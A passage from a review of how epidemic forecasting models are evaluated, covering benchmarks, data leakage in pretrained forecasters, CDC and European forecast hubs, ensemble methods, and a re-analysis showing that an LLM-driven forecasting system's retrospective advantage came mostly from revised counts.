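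They compared 11 models at horizons of one to four weeks, starting once an outbreak had eight weeks of data. ARIMA and exponential smoothing (ETS), which weights recent values most heavily, used only data from the outbreak they were forecasting. The neural networks were trained on 60% of the outbreaks, with 20% for tuning and 20% for testing. The table shows two error measures for seven of the models: the weighted interval score divided by the observed count, and a normalised squared error. Lower is better for both.

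| Model | Interval score, week 1 | Interval score, week 4 | Squared error, week 1 | Squared error, week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETS | 4.1 | 7.4 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| ARIMA | 4.0 | 9.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| LSTM | 4.5 | 5.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Simple feed-forward network (MLP) | 3.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| N-BEATS | 2.7 | 4.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| N-HiTS | 2.8 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) | 2.7 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

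For forecasts one week ahead, ETS was best by squared error, and N-BEATS or the TFT was best by interval score. For forecasts four weeks ahead, the simple feed-forward network was best on both measures. ETS did best before the peak of an outbreak and the TFT did best after it. Feed-forward models, including N-BEATS and N-HiTS, did consistently well in both phases. All the models did worse on polio and smallpox than on influenza.

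ARIMA beat the LSTM one week ahead on both measures and lost to it four weeks ahead. That could explain some of the disagreement among the small studies, which mixed horizons. But this LSTM was trained on about 6,500 other outbreaks, so its result does not apply to an LSTM trained on only one short series.

The networks had a further advantage because their training and test data overlapped. Adiga and colleagues assigned outbreaks to the two sets at random, regardless of date, so a network could learn from one state's influenza season and then forecast the same season in a neighboring state. They also added four weeks to each end of every outbreak, so two consecutive outbreaks in one place can share weeks even when one is in the training set and the other is in the test set. ARIMA and ETS did not benefit from either overlap. Assigning whole years or whole diseases to the test set would be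 a stricter check.

Like the number of regions, the number of outbreaks overstates the evidence. The collection has 867 outbreaks of influenza-like illness from 15 years, or about 58 a year. If outbreaks had a correlation of 0.5 within each year and none between years, they would be worth about 30 independent outbreaks, which is still far more than any single series provides.

### Pretrained forecasters and leakage

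A pretrained forecaster's parameters are already set, so it uses the local counts only as input, while other models have to estimate their parameters from a short local history. *EpiCastBench* includes a tuberculosis dataset from China with just 60 monthly observations. On that dataset, the pretrained model Chronos-2 had a short-term scaled error of 0.78, against 1.28 for the best model without pretraining. When early counts don't determine an epidemic's final size, a pretrained model can only draw on how similar-looking series usually continued.

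This creates a new problem, because the "usual" series may include the one in the test. Shchur and colleagues distinguish two kinds of *leakage*. A model may have trained on the test period itself, which directly inflates its accuracy, or on the earlier part of the same series, so the series is no longer new to it. Holding back the last weeks prevents neither kind if the whole series was already online when the training data were collected.

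In their benchmark, developers must report which tasks overlap with their model's training data. Developers reported overlap on 28% of tasks for Moirai-2.0, 10% for a recent version of TimesFM and 0% for Chronos-2. The researchers replace a model's score on each reported task with that of Chronos-Bolt, an older model with no overlap. As a check, they left out Moirai-2.0 and the 10 tasks reported for any other model, and the ranking of the remaining models did not change.

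The check covers only the overlap that developers report. Shchur and colleagues consider self-reporting the only practical option for a public benchmark, since detecting whether a model was trained on a particular dataset remains an open research problem. Their rule also does not count the same data at another frequency as leakage, so a model trained on daily COVID-19 counts could be tested on the weekly totals as if they were new. The definition may also be too narrow for epidemics because training on one country's winter wave gives a model data similar to its neighbour's.

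Leakage is a real risk for *EpiCastBench* because its data are public and every series had ended by May 2024, before Chronos-2 appeared. Its list of limitations does not include leakage. Chronos-2, which was trained largely on synthetic series, did about as well as TimesFM, which was trained on more real ones. This is somewhat reassuring, because TimesFM should probably have been well ahead if memorised test data explained the lead.

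There is also better evidence that these models beat a forecast that repeats the last value, though little of it concerns disease. Across the 100 tasks in *fev-bench*, the typical error of Chronos-2 was about 45% lower than that of this simple forecast. Only seven of the tasks are epidemic series, one on influenza-like illness in Europe and six on versions of UK COVID-19 data. Most of the others come from energy, retail and cloud computing.

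Withholding the test data or collecting forecasts before the outcome exists would prevent the leak. Shchur and colleagues see both as complements to an open benchmark, because developers need quick, detailed feedback on where a model fails.

### The average winner and the outbreak at hand

The model with the best average may not be the best one for the single outbreak a health agency has to forecast. The benchmarks give this objection some support. Besides the five winners on five datasets, neither pretrained model had the lowest scaled error on seven of the 40 datasets in the short-term results of *EpiCastBench*, and five different models won those seven. Some margins were tiny, such as 0.587 against 0.588 for tuberculosis in Japan, but for dengue in Brazil XGBoost had an error of 0.95 and Chronos-2 had an error of 1.61.

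To act on this variation, the agency would have to predict which model suits its own series. The benchmark paper suggests disease type as a guide, with classical models doing better on mosquito-borne diseases. The short-term results give this little support. A pretrained model had the lowest scaled error on seven of the nine dengue datasets, and the two exceptions, Brazil and the Philippines, are the only monthly ones, so the time scale could explain them just as well as the disease. Epidemic phase may be a better guide, since Adiga et al. and Béchade et al. both found that it changed the ranking of models, but a forecaster often cannot tell whether the peak has passed.

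Part of the variation is also noise. Each dataset's winner comes from a short test, so the true differences between series must be smaller than the observed ones.

An agency can start from a benchmark and adjust it with local data. Suppose that across many past epidemics model A led model B by 3 deaths a week on average, and that A's true lead varied between epidemics with a standard deviation of 5. Before the agency has any local data, A has about a 73% chance of being better in a new epidemic. Suppose B then wins the agency's own 20-week comparison by 5 deaths a week, with the same standard error as before, 9.35. If the agency weights the benchmark and the local comparison by their precision, A still has an expected lead of 1.2 deaths a week and a 61% chance of being better. B would have to win the local comparison by more than 10.5 deaths a week to become the better choice.

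Whether a local win is enough to favour B depends on how much the true lead varies between epidemics. If the standard deviation of the lead were 15 instead of 5, a win of just over 1.2 deaths a week would be enough. An agency could estimate this variation from a benchmark that published the lead and its standard error for every series, but not from an average rank.

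## Forecasts scored in real time during COVID-19 and after

The benchmarks in the previous section all used counts that were already public, so tuning and leakage were possible. A *forecast hub* prevents both by collecting forecasts from many teams, in one format, before anyone knows the outcome.

### How a forecast hub works

A laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub with the CDC in April 2020. By May 2022 it held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. The CDC has also run FluSight, a yearly influenza forecasting challenge, since 2013. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control started a similar hub for respiratory illness, RespiCast, in 2023.

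*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical weekly routine. Teams used data up to Monday and submitted their forecasts by Tuesday afternoon. They forecast cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead, for weeks ending on a Saturday, so a "one-week" forecast extended only five days past the latest data. Most teams gave a median and eleven prediction intervals, from which the hub computed a weighted interval score (WIS). The hub also scored a baseline that repeated the previous week's count.

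This routine removes several problems of the small studies. Forecast origins follow a fixed calendar, which rules out split mining. All teams forecast the same targets and are compared with the same baseline. They must also use the counts available on the forecast date, including any errors. On 24 November 2020, Poland added 22,000 cases from earlier weeks to its record, and only two teams, both Polish, adjusted their forecasts for it.

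Teams can still skip weeks, and a model that forecasts only quiet weeks will have a low average error. In *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, one model had an average error of 5% for US cases, while the next best had 31%. But the leading model's team forecast only a short period, in which cases never changed direction, and then stopped submitting.

Many hubs therefore compare models two at a time, using only the forecasts that both made:

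$$\theta_{ij}=\frac{\text{average WIS of model } i}{\text{average WIS of model } j}$$

A model's *relative WIS* is the geometric mean of these ratios over all its rivals, divided by the baseline's own geometric mean. A value below 1 means the model beat the baseline. Suppose the baseline scores 10 in quiet weeks and 100 in a surge. Model A forecasts only the quiet weeks and scores 9. Model B forecasts equal numbers of quiet and surge weeks and scores 8 and 80. Their raw averages are 9 and 44, which makes B look about five times worse, but their relative scores are 0.9 and 0.8. The adjustment corrects the ranking, although it cannot show how A would have done in the surge.

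Twenty weeks of one national series give each team in a hub only 20 one-week forecasts, the same number that a rolling-origin evaluation of old data would give. Teams may also revise their models as they go, so early and late forecasts under one name can come from different methods.

### Forty weeks of US deaths

Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the predictive accuracy of COVID-19 forecasts*, applied the small-sample versions of the Diebold-Mariano test to the US hub's forecasts of cumulative COVID-19 deaths in the United States. They tested eight teams that had submitted forecasts for every week from 20 June 2020 to 20 March 2021, a total of 40 weeks. They also tested two *ensembles*, or combined forecasts. The CDC's ensemble drew on all eligible models, while the "core ensemble" averaged only the eight teams' forecasts.

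Their baseline used no epidemiology. Each week they fitted a quadratic curve to the last five totals,

$$y_t=\beta_0+\beta_1t+\beta_2t^2+u_t$$

and extended it up to four weeks ahead, never letting the forecast fall below the current total.

The forecast errors became much more volatile in early November 2020. The standard deviation of the CDC ensemble's one-week errors rose from about 700 deaths to 3,700. Coroneo and colleagues therefore split the data into two 20-week halves and tested each separately. They suggest that the more transmissible Alpha variant was partly responsible, but the CDC expected that variant to dominate only by March 2021. The winter surge in deaths seems a more likely cause of a jump in November.

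The table gives the fixed-b statistics for absolute error. A positive value means the forecast was more accurate than the baseline, and an asterisk marks values beyond ±2.57, the 5% critical value for 20 weeks. The 10% critical value is ±2.09.

| Forecast | Jun–Oct, 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks | Nov–Mar, 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | −2.83* | −0.34 | 1.45 | 2.15 | −3.99* | −1.16 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
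| UMass Amherst | −2.23 | 1.66 | 2.94* | 2.95* | −2.70* | −0.75 | 1.73 | 2.45 |
| Arizona | −1.99 | −1.38 | −0.51 | 0.69 | −2.85* | −1.88 | −0.77 | 0.06 |
| Georgia Tech | −1.15 | 1.20 | 3.62* | 4.06* | −3.08* | −1.83 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Northeastern | −2.25 | −0.65 | 1.41 | 1.59 | −2.50 | 0.18 | 1.67 | 2.07 |
| Predictive Science | −4.82* | −3.02* | −0.52 | 0.09 | −2.64* | −0.90 | −0.64 | −0.41 |
| Los Alamos | −3.53* | −1.86 | −0.93 | −0.24 | −2.33 | −0.21 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
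| Johns Hopkins | −2.65* | 1.19 | 0.71 | −0.31 | −6.68* | −5.43* | −0.88 | 0.36 |
| CDC ensemble | −1.84 | 1.88 | 3.07* | 3.45* | −2.76* | −0.64 | 1.10 | 1.49 |
| Core ensemble | −2.99* | 1.38 | 2.94* | 3.47* | −3.25* | −1.04 | 0.71 | 1.22 |

One week ahead, the quadratic curve beat every team and both ensembles in both halves, and the difference was significant in 13 of the 20 comparisons. Its average error was 654 deaths in the first half and 2,415 in the second, compared with 945 and 4,943 for the CDC ensemble. The path of a cumulative total rarely bends much within a week, so extending it works well. However, the standard deviation of the curve's errors over the 40 weeks rose about sixfold from one-week to four-week forecasts, while the CDC ensemble's roughly doubled.

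At three and four weeks ahead, the order changed. In the first half, Georgia Tech, UMass Amherst and both ensembles significantly beat the baseline. Four weeks ahead, the CDC ensemble missed by 1,899 deaths on average and the baseline by 6,541. Three of these wins at three weeks were narrow under the other small-sample test, fixed-m, with statistics of 2.782, 2.789 and 2.798 against a critical value of 2.78, so one slightly different week could have changed those results.

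In the second half, no team or ensemble beat the baseline at the 5% level. But the CDC ensemble's average lead over the baseline at four weeks grew from about 4,600 deaths to 5,700. Its test statistic fell because the implied standard error of that lead almost tripled, from about 1,350 to 3,840. Northeastern's error was 48% below the baseline's, but its statistic of 2.07 was not significant even at the 10% level. Coroneo and colleagues warn against taking the lack of significance as evidence that the models were less valuable that winter.

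Even with all 40 weeks of data, only UMass Amherst had significantly lower absolute error than the baseline when forecasting four weeks ahead. More models had done so in the first 20 weeks alone. The extra weeks added information, but they also added volatile errors that raised the estimated variance.

The one-week errors were strongly correlated too, although the errors of the best possible one-week forecasts would not be. Over the 40 weeks, the correlation between neighbouring weeks' errors was 0.83 for UMass Amherst and 0.71 for the CDC ensemble. Part of this comes from the jump in November, since the UMass correlation was 0.33 within the first half and 0.71 within the second. In the researchers' simulations with 20 weeks and strong correlation, a test with the usual critical value of 1.96 found a nonexistent difference 19% of the time, compared with 10% for the fixed-b test and 6% for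 the fixed-m test. The stricter fixed-m results are therefore worth checking, and only 4 of the 20 one-week defeats were significant under that test.

Coroneo and colleagues split the sample after seeing the errors, although using equal halves left them little freedom. They also calculated the baseline's forecasts afterwards, which gave the baseline a small advantage if they used counts that the CDC had since corrected. A different baseline, a simple autoregression on the logarithm of weekly deaths, gave similar results. The table contains 80 tests, but the critical value of 2.57 applies to one test at a time. The eight significant wins are not independent, because they come from four forecasts of the same weeks and both ensembles include the winning teams.

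The result depended on how error was measured. The teams tended to predict too few deaths. When the researchers used an error measure that penalises underprediction more heavily, they almost never found a significant difference beyond one week. The hub had told teams that it would score absolute error, so they might have submitted higher forecasts under another rule.

### A protocol deposited in advance

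Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues decided how they would evaluate the forecasts before forecasting began. They deposited their protocol in a public registry on 8 October 2020, and the first forecasts followed on 12 October. The study ran for ten weeks, to 19 December, with 13 teams.

The protocol specified the main error measure (the WIS), the main data source and the main ensemble, which took the median of the teams' forecasts. A team that skipped a week received the worst score any other team had for that target, so no team could gain by skipping weeks when the outlook was uncertain. The researchers did not report an average score for any team that missed more than a third of the weeks.

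The researchers departed from the protocol in two ways. They added two baselines later, and during the autumn they moved the three- and four-week-ahead forecasts to a supplement because changing restrictions made case forecasts at those horizons unreliable. Readers can see both changes because the original plan is public.

The table gives average scores one week ahead, where lower is better.

| Series | Repeat last week | Median ensemble | Best single model |
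|---|---|---|---|
| German cases | 12,998 | 8,094 | 5,709 (Epi1Ger) |
| German deaths | 263 | 135 | 120 (EpiNow2) |
| Polish cases | 18,119 | 8,862 | 7,041 (EpiNow2) |
| Polish deaths | 275 | 148 | 147 (MOCOS) |

The ensemble beat the baseline on all four series but was never the best forecast. EpiNow2, a model based on the reproduction number, was the best single model for Polish cases, but its two-week-ahead forecasts of Polish deaths scored worse than the baseline's (781 against 529). Researchers who looked only at Polish cases would therefore have judged EpiNow2 differently from those who looked only at Polish deaths over the same ten weeks.

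Almost no model clearly beat the baseline at forecasting cases more than one or two weeks ahead. The baseline repeats the last value, so it always forecasts a plateau, and German cases were roughly flat for about half of the study. The researchers give this as one reason the baseline did well.

They called conclusions from ten weeks "necessarily preliminary" and noted that the models' relative performance had fluctuated considerably. They found no clear sign that one type of model was better than another, but said the short study period may have hidden a difference.

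*National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* covers 15 models in the next phase of the same pre-registered study, from January to April 2021. Many beat a simple baseline up to four weeks ahead, for cases as well as deaths. Restrictions were more stable in those months, which made forecasting easier, although the March rebound in cases caused by the Alpha variant was still hard to predict. The poor results for longer case forecasts in autumn 2020 were therefore partly due to conditions at the time.

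### Do rankings last from one wave to the next?

The US deaths data allow a direct check of whether a model that forecasts well in one period also does so in the next. Suppose someone had chosen the team with the lowest average error in the first 20 weeks and relied on it for the following 20. The table uses Coroneo and colleagues' average absolute errors. Its last column gives the correlation between the eight teams' ranks in the two halves, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

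| Horizon | Best team, Jun–Oct | Its rank, Nov–Mar | Its error, Nov–Mar | CDC ensemble's error, Nov–Mar | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Northeastern | 2nd of 8 | 4,516 | 4,943 | −0.02 |
| 2 weeks | UMass Amherst | 3rd | 6,399 | 6,274 | 0.00 |
| 3 weeks | UMass Amherst | 2nd | 7,354 | 7,518 | 0.36 |
| 4 weeks | Georgia Tech | 3rd | 11,601 | 9,422 | 0.40 |

No team kept first place at any horizon, but every early winner stayed in the top three. The rest of the order changed a lot. For one-week forecasts, Los Alamos rose from seventh to first and Johns Hopkins fell from fifth to last. With eight teams, these correlations are very imprecise, and chance alone could produce values between about −0.7 and 0.7.

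Choosing the early winner would have worked about as well as using the CDC ensemble for forecasts up to three weeks ahead, but would have given a 23% larger error at four weeks. Northeastern's performance relative to the ensemble changed the most. Its four-week-ahead error was 2.6 times the ensemble's in the first half, but it beat the ensemble significantly at all horizons in the second half.

For US cases, *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* divides the pandemic into four waves and finds that a different model was best in each. The table gives the average percentage error of forecasts made four weeks ahead.

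| Wave | Best model | Its error | Repeat last value | Models that beat two simple baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Aug 2020 | Columbia-UNC | 14% | 31% | 4 |
| Sep 2020–Feb 2021 | IQVIA | 5% | 37% | 13 |
| Feb–Jul 2021 | University of Southern California | 32% | 74% | 32 |
| Jul 2021–Jan 2022 | Los Alamos | 28% | 47% | 17 |

These winners are not fully comparable, because a model could qualify with forecasts for only a quarter of the dates in a wave, and IQVIA's 5% comes from a short period without a turning point. Even so, a researcher who studied only one of these waves would have picked a model that did not lead in the next.

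The results for influenza are more encouraging. In *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024) scored weekly forecasts of hospital admissions across 50 states, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico. Ten individual models qualified in both seasons. These are the relative scores of six of them and of the hub's ensemble.

| Model | 2021–22 | 2022–23 |
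|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon time series | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Predictive Science | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| UMass trends ensemble | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Northeastern (MOBS-GLEAM) | 1.02 | 0.61 |
| University of Virginia ensemble | 1.27 | 1.11 |
| Signature Science (CREG) | 1.97 | 1.33 |
| FluSight ensemble | 0.82 | 0.77 |

The rank correlation between seasons for the ten models is about 0.83, far higher than for the eight teams that forecast US deaths. The three best models in the first season were all in the top four in the second, and the two worst stayed in the bottom two. The FluSight scores average over 52 places and four horizons, so luck in a single series matters less. The ten are also the models that teams chose to submit again, so they may be steadier than the ones that dropped out.

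Even here, the top model changed from season to season. Northeastern's model came 8th of 23 in 2021–22, slightly worse than the baseline, and first in 2022–23. *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate influenza hospitalizations* lists the CDC's top five for 2023–24. Northeastern came fifth, and the new leader, a UMass model called flusion, had not been in the previous season's top five. The FluSight ensemble came second, fifth and second over the three seasons.

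Some of these changes in rank reflect real improvement rather than luck. InfluPaint, which forecasts influenza with the kind of neural network used to generate images, ranked 9th of 17 on absolute error in its first season. It then fell to near the bottom before rising to among the top models in 2024–25. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* attributes the rise to better algorithms and training data, so the first-season ranking applied to an earlier version of the model.

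### Why combined forecasts are the steadiest winners

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, the longest US comparison, covers 28 models, 55 places and 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. The ensemble had the best overall score, with a relative WIS of 0.61 compared with 0.63 and 0.64 for the best single models. It was the only model to rank in the top half for more than 75% of the targets it forecast, but it made the single best forecast less often than any other model. Every individual model was best for some target, and different models led in different phases.

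Averaging explains both facts. Suppose that 100 people die in a week, and two models forecast 90 and 130. They miss by 10 and 30, while their average, 110, misses by 10. If they had forecast 110 and 130, the average would have missed by 20, which is exactly the mean of the two misses. More generally, for $K$ models with errors $e_1,\dots,e_K$,

$$\left|\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}e_k\right|\le\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}|e_k|$$

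so the average forecast can never do worse than the average of its members' errors. When errors fall on both sides of the outcome, they partly cancel and it does better. But with many models, some member will usually happen to lie closer to the outcome. The hubs mostly use the median rather than the mean, because one wild forecast barely moves it. The inequality does not strictly hold for a median, though the reasoning is similar.

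The gain depends on how correlated the models' errors are, as the value of extra series did in the benchmarks. If the models are equally accurate and every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, most of the gain comes from the first few models. Averaging two reduces the typical error by 13%, averaging four reduces it by 21%, and averaging an unlimited number would reduce it by 29%.

Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, found the same pattern in real forecasts. They recombined models from the European COVID-19 hub for five countries and 52 weekly forecast dates. The largest gains usually came between two and four models, and nearly all combinations of four or more beat the baseline. Larger ensembles also differed less from one another, so the choice of members matters less. Mixing mechanistic and statistical models brought no clear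 advantage.

The European results support the ensemble on a wider scale. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* covers 32 countries over a year, and its ensemble beat more than four fifths of the individual models' results for cases and about nine tenths for deaths. In *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026), the ensemble beat both the baseline and the individual models in most of 26 countries and most weekly rounds, for both influenza-like illness and acute respiratory infections, in the winters of 2023/24 and 2024/25. Its lead shrank in some weeks, probably because fewer teams took part, data were noisier or reports arrived late.

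Combining models does not remove an error that they all share. The CDC ensemble underpredicted US deaths in the winter of 2020–21 because most of its members did. During the 2022–23 influenza season, the weekly share of outcomes inside the FluSight ensemble's 95% intervals fell as low as 29% for forecasts one week ahead and 15% for forecasts four weeks ahead. *Multi-model ensembles in infectious disease and public health* also describes a West Nile virus challenge in which the historical average beat most models and the ensemble.

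*Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that ensembles did significantly better than other types of model for US cases overall, but not significantly better than the simple baselines, and in the first wave none of them beat the last-value forecast. However, the study's "ensemble" category is a poor measure of the hub's own combination because it includes systems that single teams built, and even the hub's baseline. Cases are also harder to forecast than deaths, which follow cases with a delay.

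A model can be useful in an ensemble without outscoring the other models. In the German and Polish study, a plain time-series model had very wide intervals and mediocre scores, yet it probably helped the ensemble by offsetting the other models' overconfidence. Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, measure this contribution by estimating how much an ensemble's score changes when a given model joins it.

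### Can a forecaster pick the winners from recent weeks?

If skill persisted from month to month, a hub could do better by using only the models that had recently done well. Becker and colleagues tested this by selecting the best 3, 5, 8 or 10 models at each forecast date, based on their scores over the previous four weeks, and combining them with and without extra weight for the better ones. Averaged over the five countries, most of these ensembles scored about the same as the median of all models. For deaths, selection more often made the forecasts worse.

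Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, tried a similar approach on three seasons of FluSight forecasts. They gave more weight to models that had scored well over the previous two, four or six weeks, and combined the forecasts by a weighted median or mean. The table shows each method's score for national hospital admissions relative to that of the plain median of all models. Values below 1 are better.

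| Method and weeks used for weighting | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| Median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| Mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

No method beat the plain median in all three seasons. At least one did each season, but that is a weak result when there are six to choose from after the fact. The six-week median was best or joint best in the first two seasons, but a forecaster who then adopted it would have had worse national forecasts than the plain median in 2024–25. The weighted mean over two weeks had more than twice the plain median's error in the first season and the lowest error in the third. Frutos and colleagues suggest that short windows may suit seasons with several peaks and rapid changes,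 but a forecaster would have to know in advance which kind of season was coming.

The results were more consistent for states and territories, where both methods that used two weeks of scores beat the plain median in every season, by 2% to 13%. Recent skill was probably more useful there because weights based on dozens of places contain less noise than weights based on one national series. Frutos and colleagues still think the plain median may be the better default until one weighting method proves consistent. Someone with a single series from a single wave has less data than any of these methods used, and no later season in which to test the choice.

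## A retrospective win for the 2024/25 season and its real-time check

A hub's combined forecast is hard to beat, but Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), a team at Google, claimed to have beaten one by a wide margin in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*. Their claim concerned forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States in the 2024/25 season. The paper appeared in *Nature* on 19 May 2026, and Dorfman and Brenner (2026) announced it the same day in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*. Bracher and Funk (2026) re-analysed the forecasts in August 2026, in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, and concluded that almost all of the gain came from corrected counts that were not yet available when the forecasts would have been made. By then, a revised version of the system had spent a winter forecasting in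 real time.

The system, ERA, uses a large language model to write forecasting code, run it and rewrite it to improve its score. A search procedure keeps every version and chooses which to rewrite next, so the system can return to an old idea when a new one stops improving. Aygün and colleagues compared ERA with the CDC's COVID-19 hub, whose teams forecast weekly admissions in 52 states and territories for the current week and the next three. Over the season, ERA's weighted interval score (WIS) averaged 25.9, against 29.1 for the hub's ensemble, an 11% improvement.

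### How the system chose its models

The researchers ran a new search every two weeks, and each search tried 2,000 versions of the code. It ranked the versions by their error on forecasts from six weekly dates, and the winner forecast from the weeks that followed. The first search ranked versions on forecasts dated 5 October to 9 November 2024, and its winner forecast from 16 November. The fourteen rounds extended the test dates to the end of May 2025.

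This design is much stronger than most of the single-series comparisons described earlier. The forecast origin moves through a whole season, the search does not choose a program by its test score, and the program is compared with a strong forecast that dozens of experts helped to make. Its weakness is that, according to the methods section by Aygün and colleagues, it used the counts available on 1 May 2025 for the entire season, "ignoring potential differences in data available at the date of forecast". The test dates run past 1 May, so the last rounds must have used a later download, but those counts would also have been more complete than the ones forecasters saw at the time.

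### How revised counts leak the future

A *data revision* is a later correction to a count that was incomplete or wrong when first published. Some hospitals report late, and some admissions are later reclassified. Suppose that 400 people in a state enter hospital with COVID-19 one week, but only 300 of them have been reported when forecasters need the count. The next week, 420 people enter hospital. A forecaster who repeats the latest count predicts 300 and misses by 120. A researcher who uses the same method a year later, with the corrected count, predicts 400 and misses by 20.

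Many retrospective studies use final counts, including the benchmark of eleven datasets by Lyu and colleagues. Every model in that benchmark had the final counts, so all of them probably look better than they would in practice, but their ranking may be less affected. In the 2024/25 comparison, only ERA had the final counts, because the hub's teams had submitted their forecasts months earlier using preliminary counts.

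Corrected counts could also have influenced which program won each search. A program that treats the latest count as exact will do well if that count is final. In real time the count may be wrong, so a careful forecaster would use wider ranges. Aygün and colleagues noted that ERA's ranges for April 2025 were much narrower than the ensemble's and still contained the outcomes, and took this as a sign of greater precision. The narrower ranges could equally reflect more certainty about the starting point.

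The published schedule suggests a second possible leak, unrelated to revisions. A forecast dated 9 November covers the weeks ending on 9, 16, 23 and 30 November. If the search scored all four weeks, it chose its first program partly for how well that program predicted the weeks ending 16 to 30 November, and the program then forecast those same weeks from 16 November. In that case, across the six dates, a forecaster working in real time would not yet have known a quarter of the outcomes used to choose programs.

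### The referee's question

In the published *Peer Review File* (2026), one referee asked whether the system had simply been lucky. When COVID-19 is quiet, a low, constant forecast with a narrow range can score very well. The referee asked for plots of the actual forecasts to rule this out. Aygün and colleagues added them and concluded that the gains came from better accuracy in many periods, "rather than statistical artifacts".

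Bracher and Funk also noticed in the plots that the ensemble's forecasts for Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico repeatedly started from a level that did not match the counts plotted just before them. The teams had probably seen different numbers. The plots alone could not confirm this, so Bracher and Funk asked for the underlying forecasts, which the Google team shared and has since made public.

### Where the gain came from

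Holiday weeks are especially prone to revisions. For forecasts dated 28 December 2024, ERA's mean WIS was 49 and the ensemble's was 73. That date accounted for 28% of the season's total gain.

Bracher and Funk then looked at *state-weeks*, meaning one place on one forecast date, with the four horizons averaged. There were 1,430 of them. In the nine where the latest count later changed by the most admissions, ERA averaged 88 and the ensemble 189. The share of the total gain that came from these nine is

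$$\frac{9\times(189-88)}{1430\times(29.1-25.9)}=\frac{909}{4576}\approx20\%$$

Nine state-weeks are 0.6% of the total. Some of them may fall in the holiday week, so the 20% and the 28% cannot be added together.

They then divided the state-weeks into five groups by how much the latest count available to forecasters later changed. The ratio in the table is ERA's mean WIS divided by the ensemble's, so 0.69 means that ERA's score was 31% lower.

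| Later change in the latest count | Share of state-weeks | ERA's WIS relative to the ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All | 100% | 0.89 |

ERA and the ensemble were equally accurate where the counts barely changed. Grouping by the size of the change in admissions gives a similar result, with a ratio of 1.01 for changes of at most one admission and 0.81 for changes of more than 25. The last group contains 19% of the state-weeks and, by a calculation from the published ratios, supplied about three quarters of the total gain.

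The top row also suggests that the possible leak through the search schedule mattered little. The leak would have helped ERA everywhere, including where the counts never changed, but ERA had no lead there.

Bracher and Funk attribute virtually the entire gain to revisions, which may be slightly too strong. ERA still led by 8% where the latest count changed by only 1% to 5%. Some of that lead could be real skill, and some could be leakage, because earlier weeks may also have been revised and the groups reflect only changes to the latest count. Large revisions also probably cluster in holiday weeks and in places with patchy reporting, where forecasting is harder and a better model could gain a larger lead. Bracher and Funk re-scored existing forecasts. Rerunning the searches with the counts available on each date would show how much of the lead remains.

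They write that matching the hub's ensemble without a team of epidemiologists "remains impressive", though less so than beating it by 11%. They offered to link to any reply from the original researchers, but the 6 August 2026 version of their paper links to none. The dispute is fairly narrow, since Aygün and colleagues had disclosed that they used later data and seem to have underestimated how much it mattered.

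### A winter in real time

Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the first, used a later version of the system to forecast influenza, COVID-19 and RSV in the United States in real time during the 2025/26 season. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (2026) reports that an ensemble of the system's machine-written models "consistently matched or outperformed" the CDC's hub ensembles, including for RSV, where the system had little past data to learn from. Bracher and Funk report that it topped the leader boards for all three diseases.

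The CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* lists Google Science AI among the teams that had submitted forecasts. This time the Google team had to work from the same incomplete counts as the other teams.

Because the method changed between the two seasons, this result does not confirm the 11% claim for 2024/25, and Bracher and Funk's finding does not cast doubt on the real-time result. In 2024/25, ERA chose one program every two weeks based on six weeks of scores. In the new season it combined many programs into an ensemble, and the researchers told the journal's referee that they were using a single piece of code for each disease all winter. Earlier evidence from the hubs suggests that both changes should help, since combining forecasts cancels some of their errors and choosing models by their recent scores rarely improved on the plain median.

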